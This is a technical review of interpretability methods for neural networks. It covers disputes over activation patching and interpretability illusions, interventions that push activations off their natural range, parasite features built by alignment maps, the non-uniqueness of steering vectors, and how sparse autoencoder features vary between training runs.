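The first part has no effect on the output, since 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, a fifth of the original change. Yet Makelov and colleagues had used this neuron as their example of a direction that really carries the signal.

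The same calculation for $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives 2.6, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on the test than the real one. These figures depend on the length of the remaining part. The original code rescales that part to length 1, as Wu and colleagues note. Rescaling gives an output of exactly 5 for both directions, although they say it would make the third neuron look even worse. With or without rescaling, the test fails to identify the route that the small network uses. A network with a single output is an extreme case, though, and in GPT-2 small the test did distinguish the MLP direction from the one in the residual stream.

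It's also debatable whether the small network has only one route. We can describe its first two neurons by their sum and difference:

$$p = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y = \sqrt{2}\,p - \sqrt{2}\,q + h_3.$$

On an input $x$, the three terms are $x$, $-x$ and $x$. In this description, $p$ and $h_3$ each carry a copy of the input and $q$ cancels one of them. Patching $p$ changes the sum to $x' - x + x = x'$. The formulas are equivalent, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the description in which $p$ is inactive.

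Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels are artificial in this network. They reply that in GPT-2, a similar change of description would have to mix an MLP layer's activations with those of the residual stream. They also argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that communicate. They find it implausible that all these layers contain two real copies of the signal that happen to cancel.

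Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything, since they often get much higher values in their own work, including about 85% in one study of a language model. They also argue that removing part of a preference need not change behaviour. If there are only two options and the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components usually contribute to a behaviour, and three with an effect of this size would flip the answer.

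Wu and colleagues point out that, in the experiment on facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Any network that gives the answer will then fit the matching algorithm, which is just "return the source's answer". DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples. The criticism is fair for the Eiffel Tower experiment, but it does not apply to the name position experiment, where the test sentences were new.

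The two sides disagree about what it means for a network to use a feature. If it means that changing the feature controls the output as the algorithm predicts, then $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ qualifies, and Wu and colleagues are right that no one has been deceived. But a successful patch is not enough evidence if using a feature means that it affects the output through this direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case on the narrower question of where the feature is represented, because a patch that works even with random weights cannot show that the layer learned to represent name position. The two sides had some common ground. Wu and colleagues reproduced the direction in the residual stream with an IIA of 70%, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov,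 Lange and colleagues, 2024).

### Activations that no input produces

In the small network, the patch sets $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions push activations outside their natural range, and when this matters.

Patching can produce unnatural activations even when every inserted number is natural. Suppose that the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, we get (1, 1), which is $\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching enough pairs will always produce such points, unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

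They then examined three methods in real models: patching with the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. To compare the changed activations with natural ones, they measured how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline distance, which they got by comparing the natural activations with themselves.

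This divergence from natural activations can be harmless. If the change lies in the nullspace of the next matrix, multiplying by that matrix removes it, and the rest of the network computes exactly what it would have otherwise. If a later layer depends only on whether a number is positive, replacing a 5 with a 2 leaves the output the same, even if the resulting combination of activations never occurs naturally. Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. A change in the nullspace is harmless to a claim about a layer's output, but not to one about what each weight contributes.

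Grant and colleagues also construct a case where the divergence is misleading. A layer receives four numbers, $(a, b, c, d)$, and has three neurons:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d).$$

The network answers "class A" if the neurons' total is positive. Each class has two possible activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this vector to the class B activations:

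| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes both answers to class A, but the first change happens through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation of either class. The researcher has found a vector that controls the answer but hasn't learned how the network recognises class A.

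Grant and colleagues check this by moving the altered activation to the nearest blend of class A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the total is 0 and the answer is no longer class A. They conclude that divergence caused the original effect. However, the network does not classify this point as class A even though it is the exact average of the two class A activations, so staying between natural activations does not guarantee natural behaviour either.

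An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in other contexts. Suppose the network has a third possible answer, C, and the context supplies a number $v$. The scores are now $u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3$ for A, 0.25 for B and $u_3 + v - 1$ for C, with A winning ties. For (0, 0, 1, 0), the vector changes the answer from B to A when $v$ is below 0.75, but from B to C when $v$ is between 0.75 and 1.25. Above 1.25, the answer is C with or without the vector. Tests in contexts where $v$ is small would miss this side effect, and nobody can test a language model in every context.

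To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, they average the natural activations of inputs that already have the values the swap is supposed to produce. The penalty grows as the swapped activation $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ moves away from that average $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{\mathbf{h}}, \bar{\mathbf{h}})\right).$$

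Here $L_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual loss, and $\epsilon$ weights the penalty. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\epsilon$ brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

A second version uses only the penalty and applies it only to the directions that represent the algorithm's variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on a small network that sorted artificial activations into ten classes. The distance between swapped and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was above 99% with either loss. The map also worked better on classes from a different part of the data, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes across training runs. This is evidence that divergence does harm in practice, but it comes from a simple artificial task. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence can still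 open hidden routes, and they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

### Joining two unrelated directions

An intervention may create the effect it appears to discover even if it keeps activations close to natural ones. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes spurious features made from directions that the network does use, but for different purposes. For example, a language model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its number to choose between "is" and "are". An alignment map can connect gender to number, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb from "is" to "are". The resulting activation might be ordinary for a sentence with a plural subject.

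Swaps with a linear map all have the same form:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}} + \big(\mathbf{r} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})\big)\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along $\mathbf{r}$ and writes it along $\mathbf{w}$. With a rotation, these are the same direction. A general invertible linear map can read along one direction and write along another, and it can amplify the difference in between. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map can build a parasite feature under three conditions:

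1. There is a *steering direction*. The output is of one kind when the activation measures more than $T$ along it, and of the other kind when it measures less than $-T$.
2. There is a *discriminative direction*, along which one class of inputs measures more than $D$ and the other less than $-D$.
3. The directions are not parallel, and the classes are compact and far enough apart:

$$\frac{G}{S} > \frac{M + T}{2D}.$$

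$S$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction. $M$ is the largest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction, and $G$ is the smallest gap between an activation and a steering threshold.

To see where the inequality comes from, suppose the directions are perpendicular and the map multiplies the difference in gender by $\lambda$ before adding it to number. A swap between two sentences with the same gender must not change the verb, so $\lambda S$ must be smaller than $G$. A swap between genders must be able to move any activation past the opposite threshold, so $2\lambda D$ must be larger than $M + T$. Some $\lambda$ meets both requirements whenever the third condition holds.

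For example, suppose masculine subjects measure between −1.3 and −1.1 for gender and feminine ones between 1.1 and 1.3. All the sentences are singular and measure between −3 and −2 for number, and both thresholds, $D$ and $T$, are 1. Then $S = 0.2$, $G = 1$ and $M = 3$, so $\lambda$ can be anything between 2 and 5, and we choose $\lambda = 3$. Take a sentence about a man that measures −1.2 for gender and −2.5 for number. If the source is about a woman and measures 1.2 for gender, the swap adds 3 × 2.4 = 7.2 to number, which raises it to 4.7 and makes the verb plural. If the source is about another man, the swap shifts number by at most 0.6, and the verb stays singular.

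The proof works only if the network's ordinary answers already match the algorithm's. The algorithm here requires plural verbs for feminine subjects. If we swap a sentence about a woman with itself, no map can change anything, so the network still outputs "is" while the algorithm outputs "are". In their experiment on this task, Sutter and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for no change when both subjects have the same gender.

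They prove a similar theorem for rotations, so the usual form of DAS can also create the effect it appears to discover. Because a rotation cannot amplify a difference, the classes must be much further apart, with $D > M + T$, which means $D > 4$ in the example. The activations must also vary little within each class along both directions.

Sutter and colleagues looked for this parasite feature in Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the activation, then applies a linear map to just two coordinates and swaps one of them. They trained on 400 sentence pairs and tested on 50 others. The swaps strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs across many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

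The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium, plain rotations did as well as the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues mention that rotations may also find parasite features there, but they do not try to settle the question.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether sentences about films or food were positive or negative. Training produced a map that controlled the verdict through the topic, even though the adjectives determined whether a sentence was positive or negative. On new sentences, swapping the topic made the intended verdict 37 times more probable relative to the other.

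### The carry in two-digit addition

No researcher would propose that gender controls verb number in English, and the model's ordinary answers would contradict that claim. A parasite feature is more likely to mislead researchers when the algorithm is plausible and the model gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues believe they have found such a case in models that add numbers.

To add 27 and 64, people usually add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A published benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that language models have a variable for the carry. Suppose the base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source problem is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. If the model has such a variable, replacing its value in the base problem with its value from the source problem should change the answer from 91 to 81.

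Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99% of such problems correctly, but a carry variable cannot be found in it using rotations. Swapping the directions found with the slightly more flexible map gave the predicted answers with high accuracy, most reliably at layer 20. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence for a carry variable.

The researchers then placed activations at points across the plane defined by the map's two special coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In the gender task, masculine and feminine sentences were separated along one diagonal, but the output changed from singular to plural along the other, perpendicular diagonal. The unaltered sentences all lay in a central region where the output stayed the same. The carry had the same layout, with problems separated along one diagonal and answers changing by 10 along the other.

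As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, where the subject's number determines the verb form. Singular and plural sentences each already lay in the region where the model produces the matching verb form, so the direction that separated the inputs could also be the one that changed the output. The diagnostic therefore distinguished a feature with a known role from one they had built to be spurious.

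Next, they ablated the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found for the carry. Accuracy on addition barely moved:

| Ablation at layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The subspace found for the carry | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces, average of 10 | 99.12% |

Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry. If the subspace held the model's only usable record of the carry, removing it should have caused far more errors. The result is slightly below the random average, so the subspace may contribute a little. Sutter and colleagues caution that self-repair could be hiding a larger loss, and they therefore treat the small loss as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not depend on the subspace.

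In a further test without ablation, they used the same difference between problems with and without a carry, but trained maps to change the answer by 1, 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition uses a carry in this way, yet every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. If the difference can control a change of 7 as easily as a change of 10, success with 10 is weak evidence of how the model adds.

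The definition of a parasite feature still depends partly on judgment, because the two directions must be causally independent and Sutter and colleagues do not define this formally. They suggest it should usually be enough that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, like gender and verb number, or that moving along one does not affect where the other changes the output. The carry does not meet the first condition, because carrying and the tens digit are closely related in arithmetic, so the case against it relies on the geometry, the ablation and the maps for other numbers.

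Llama may still have a carry variable. Sutter and colleagues point out that it could be stored non-linearly, in which case the maps they used could not find it. Finding it might require a more flexible map, but such a map would also have more ways to combine unrelated directions.

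## Different steering directions with the same effect

In steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's activations and observes how its behaviour changes. This requires no alignment map or second input. If one vector makes the model write more formally, many others, some of them at right angles to it, may have the same effect. The change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the vector is the model's representation of formality.

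### Extracting and adding a steering vector

The usual method starts with pairs of prompts that differ in the trait of interest. For formality, one prompt might ask for a professional email about quarterly results and the other for a text to a friend about the same thing. The researcher records the activation $\mathbf{h}$ for each prompt at one layer, often near the middle of the model, and averages the differences over $n$ pairs:

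$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mathbf{h}(x_i^+) - \mathbf{h}(x_i^-)\big].$$

If two pairs gave the differences (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ would be their average, (2, 1, 1). To steer the model, the researcher adds $\alpha\mathbf{v}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, to the same layer while the model processes a new prompt.

For a small push on input $x$, the effect is approximately

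$$\text{change in output} \approx \alpha\, J(x)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ has a row for each output and a column for each dimension of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that dimension on input $x$. Two steering vectors have the same first-order effect on the outputs for $x$ if their difference lies in the nullspace of $J(x)$.

Take a network whose output is $y = h_1 + \max(0, h_2)$, with a third neuron that the output ignores. When $h_2$ is positive, $J = (1, 1, 0)$. When $h_2$ is well below zero, $J = (1, 0, 0)$. Three steering vectors then have these effects at strength 1:

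| Steering vector | Change in $y$ when $h_2 = 2$ | Change in $y$ when $h_2 = -2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 5) | +1 | +1 |

The first two vectors are orthogonal, yet on the first input they have the same effect at any strength that keeps $h_2$ positive. On the second input, they differ even at strength 1. Testing a wider range of inputs can narrow the set of equivalent vectors, because two vectors stay equivalent only if every $J(x)$ maps their difference to zero. More inputs can't separate the first vector from the third, since the third neuron doesn't affect the output on any input. The formula also holds only for small steering strengths. On the second input, the second vector at strength 5 moves $h_2$ from −2 to 3 and raises the output by 3, but the approximation predicts no change.

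### An experiment with two models and five traits

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that language models have large nullspaces, so every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents. It also argues that more prompts would not help identify a unique vector, because roughly the same directions have no effect whatever the prompt.

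They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they extracted a vector $\mathbf{v}$ from 50 pairs of prompts, and other models scored how strongly the steered text showed the trait. They then added a random vector orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$ and steered with the sum on 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. Over ten random additions, the average effect size was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

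They also extracted a second vector for each trait with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Its cosine similarity with the first vector ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. The scores were still similar, with effect sizes of at most 0.25.

### Weak points in the nullspace evidence

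A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens or more. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so $J(x)$ has far more rows than columns and may have no nullspace. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept this but argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice. Their evidence is that activations at the middle layer vary appreciably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 127 of 2,048 in Qwen.

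That measures how much the activations vary, not how much the output depends on them. In the small network that Makelov and colleagues used to illustrate patching, the second neuron is zero on every input, but the output changes by 2 for each unit added to it. A count based on variation would wrongly include this neuron among the directions without effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the space they measured matches the nullspace of $J$.

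Estimates based on sensitivity weakly suggest the opposite. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) puts the effective number of dimensions that influence Gemma-2-2B's output at about 1,990 out of 2,304, averaged over ordinary text. The figure comes indirectly from sparse autoencoders of different sizes, and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well past the possible maximum. If it is roughly right, each prompt may still have many directions without effect, but these differ between prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that exact measurement is feasible, with 768 Jacobians from the middle to the last block in each of four models. It fits power laws to the sensitivities, which fall off gradually, so the number of "inert" directions would depend on the cutoff.

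Nearly inert directions can also have indirect effects. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes directions that have almost no effect when the final matrix turns activations into token scores. Some neurons write mainly to these directions, which makes the activation larger with little direct effect on the scores. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the activation's other components.

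### What the random additions tested

A random direction orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$ need not lie in the nullspace of $J$. In the small network with $J = (1, 1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0, 0)$, the vector $(0, 1, 0)$ is orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$, but adding it to $\mathbf{v}$ doubles the effect. The vector $(1, -1, 0)$ is in the nullspace but isn't orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of token scores show that the models responded to the random additions. When the random addition was as long as $\mathbf{v}$, it moved Qwen's scores 85% to 105% as far as $\mathbf{v}$ did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as far, depending on the trait.

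The paper instead emphasizes that the distance between the token scores under $\mathbf{v}$ and under $\mathbf{v}$ plus the addition was 47% to 73% of the distance between the scores under $\mathbf{v}$ and under a random vector of the same length. But geometry alone predicts a similar ratio. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, it is 1 away from the sum and about $\sqrt{2}$ away from a random vector, so a model equally sensitive to every direction, with no nullspace, would give a ratio of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 71%. Qwen's five ratios lie between 67% and 73%.

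The trait scores can stay the same simply because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, including the one that most affects formality. Adding it can therefore change thousands of token scores while barely affecting formality. The sum also contains all of $\mathbf{v}$, so the experiment shows that steering still works with added noise, which is a weaker result than showing that another direction can replace $\mathbf{v}$.

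How much noise it tolerates is unclear, because the trait tests added vectors of length 1 to $\mathbf{v}$, and the formula for $\mathbf{v}$ doesn't fix its length. The cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and the sum is 0.995 if $\mathbf{v}$ has length 10, which makes them practically the same vector, but 0.71 if $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1.

### Similar scores without a test of equivalence

A small measured difference doesn't establish that two vectors are equivalent unless the whole range of differences compatible with the data is also small. If we treat the scores as independent, a $d$ of 0.12 between two groups of 100 has a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.40, which extends to twice the cut-off. The data are also compatible with no difference, since two vectors with identical effects would give an average absolute $d$ of about 0.11 by chance.

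Other results in the same paper fit equivalence less well. In a test with 50 random directions per trait, the average effect size exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model, with a maximum of 0.29. In another test, the average effect size was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' greater variance on these traits. But the effect size $d$ is the average difference divided by the spread of the scores, so greater variance should make $d$ smaller for the same average difference.

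Two vectors can also get similar scores because neither has much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath include unsteered text in a plot of trait scores at different steering strengths, but they calculate effect sizes between steered texts. They do compare token scores against those from no steering and random steering. This shows how far the scores moved, but not whether the text became more polite.

The omission matters most for their most striking case, the two Llama vectors for sentiment with a cosine of −0.54. PCA doesn't determine which way a direction points. *EasySteer* (2025), which describes steering software, explains that $\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$ are both valid answers, so the software compares them with the positive and negative examples and flips the vector if necessary. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't describe such a step. If one of the two vectors had the opposite sign, the cosine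 would have been +0.54, and any effect of that vector on sentiment would have been reversed.

PCA can miss the trait altogether. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative partner plus the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector exactly. PCA on the differences fails because it finds the directions in which they vary, and here they are all identical.

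### Why one score cannot fix the direction

A better argument for non-uniqueness doesn't need a low-rank Jacobian. Suppose a researcher measures only formality, on 100 prompts. The relevant matrix then has one row per prompt instead of one per token, so its nullspace has at least 4,096 − 100 = 3,996 dimensions in Llama. To a first approximation, moving the steering vector along any direction in this nullspace changes none of the 100 scores. More prompts and more kinds of measurement would shrink the set of steering vectors with the same effect, but a typical steering test is far too small to narrow the set to one direction.

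Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) come closer to demonstrating this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, because they used measured sensitivities. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered A, B or C to judge whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected. The researchers found the few directions to which the choice of letter was most sensitive and kept only the part of the steering vector in their span. This part had 15.4% of the vector's squared length, so its cosine with the full vector was $\sqrt{0.154} \approx 0.39$, yet it retained 96.3% of the effect on the choice of letter.

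They also showed that a wider test can change the interpretation. During extraction, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Under that coding, steering towards the intended answer raised its score relative to the alternative by 4.63. They then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters so that A meant normal, B expected and C taboo. The vector still pushed towards the old letters, by 3.07, and moved the model away from the intended meaning by 0.97. A researcher who tested only the original coding would have concluded that the vector controlled social judgment. On another dataset of moral judgments, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

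### Other comparisons of extraction methods

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared each vector with no steering, which avoids some of the problems of the PCA comparison. They extracted vectors from Llama-2-7B-chat in seven ways, varying whether the prompts included an answer, an instruction or worked examples. Across 36 multiple-choice datasets, all seven raised the intended answer's score on average, and none was clearly best. Yet the vectors that different methods produced from the same examples had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because new samples of 200 or more examples gave almost the same vector (cosine above 0.99). The effects varied widely between individual questions, but the averages show that dissimilar vectors can all raise the intended answer's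 score.

Different methods sometimes find similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the mean difference with the direction that a logistic regression classifier uses to separate the two groups. For compassion, the cosine similarity between them was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. By contrast, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that sycophancy vectors trained for a single layer were nearly orthogonal to those trained for all layers together.

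Dissimilar vectors may act through the same mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that refusal vectors from three extraction methods worked through largely interchangeable circuits, though their pairwise cosine similarities were 0.10 to 0.42. As a simple example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but when $J = (1, 1, 0)$ both work by raising the sum of the first two coordinates. Low similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that the model has two separate representations of a trait.

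Several steering directions can have the same effect, but not every direction does. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), mean-difference vectors had an average effect of 0.124 on the intended behaviour, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of the same length. Vectors from shuffled labels also had almost no effect, as did vectors that disrupted unrelated prompts as much as the mean-difference vectors did. According to the paper, these results don't make the extracted direction unique.

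However, a random vector can itself change the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that one random direction lowered the rate of a "social" outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. A steering vector might beat a random control partly because the control made the result worse, so researchers need to compare it with both random steering and no steering.

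The kind of random vector matters too. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds: vectors from the whole activation space, vectors from the eight directions in which activations vary most, and averages of the original differences after randomly flipping their signs. The flipped averages can still point along the real vector, so they are a less strict control than they appear. If every pair gave the same difference, every flipped average would be a multiple of that difference.

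### Control without natural use

As with patching, successfully steering a model with a vector doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes, even if no other vector has the same effect.

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a steering vector controlled whether models called an external tool, but in all five models the unsteered activations at reasoning steps were nearly orthogonal to it. At tool-use steps, some activations pointed partly along the vector and others partly against it. If the vector were a simple code for the intention to use a tool, these activations should have pointed the same way. The paper suggests that steering worked because the prompt format concentrated the decision in a single token, where adding the vector was enough to change it.

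Like other interventions, steering can push activations outside their natural range. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes a search for prompts that would exactly reproduce steered activations, and reports evidence that none exist. However, no search can cover every prompt, and an inexact match might be close enough for many purposes.

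## Sparse autoencoder features that change with the training run and the dictionary size

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone, without the named trait and example prompts needed to extract a steering vector. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction means. Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn quite different dictionaries, and a larger SAE divides up the activations differently from a smaller one. These differences cast doubt on the hope, shared by many, that such a dictionary would list the features a network really uses.

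### What the training rewards

An SAE's encoder computes the features' strengths $f_i(\mathbf{a}) \ge 0$, and its decoder uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ from the dictionary's directions. In the standard version, training minimizes the average over many activations of

$$\lVert \mathbf{a} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{a}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, that keeps most strengths at zero. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. A newer type, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each activation.

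Neither term in the SAE's loss depends on what the rest of the network does with the activation. In the small network from the dispute over patching, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and only the third neuron affects the output. For positive inputs, an SAE could reconstruct this activation perfectly with the single direction (0.71, 0, 0.71). Half of that direction's squared length comes from the first neuron, which has no effect on the output.

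The sparsity penalty can also favour combinations over their parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features could have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two features. A dictionary of nine could have one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), the blue square is (1, 1). The six-feature dictionary represents it with two activations of 1, which total 2, while the nine-feature dictionary uses a single activation of 1.41 along the direction (0.71, 0.71). The nine-feature dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even if every later layer uses colour and shape separately.

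### Why the activations alone cannot settle the matter

There is a more general obstacle to recovering hidden factors from unlabelled data. Suppose two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each follow a normal distribution with the same variance, and we see only the data they produce. We can define two other factors:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

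The factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normal with the same variance, and they can account for exactly the same data. But changing $z_1$ alone changes both $u$ factors. A method that separates the $z$ factors therefore mixes the $u$ factors, and we can't tell from the data which pair is real.

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published a non-uniqueness result of this kind in 1999, for methods that look for independent factors behind non-linear data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating the factors is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. A later version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the result also holds for distributions that rotation changes, such as uniform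 ones. The result covers only independent factors and doesn't rule out success in practice.

An SAE also assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, which can be enough to identify $z$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are seldom active together, most observations can be described with one number using $z$ but need two using $u$, so a sparsity penalty favours $z$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SAEs must fail, but their answer depends on the assumption that the network's own features are the sparse ones, and the blue square shows how that assumption can be false.

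### Two training runs, two dictionaries

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Because a dictionary's features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched them across dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

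A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold for matching features, since it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Even so, two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the features in each dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The nine runs produced about 100,000 features that appeared in only one run. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

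Unmatched features tended to have worse explanations, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in another run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that a feature for country names was missing.

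Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the agreement between training runs, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the standard penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller standard SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common.

Some apparent agreement between SAEs may also come from starting their training with the same random seed. Another study matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, so those matches probably depend on the shared seed.

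### Whether the unstable features matter

One reply is that the features that disappear between runs are less important. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this with 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. That average is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and the test didn't use the encoder.

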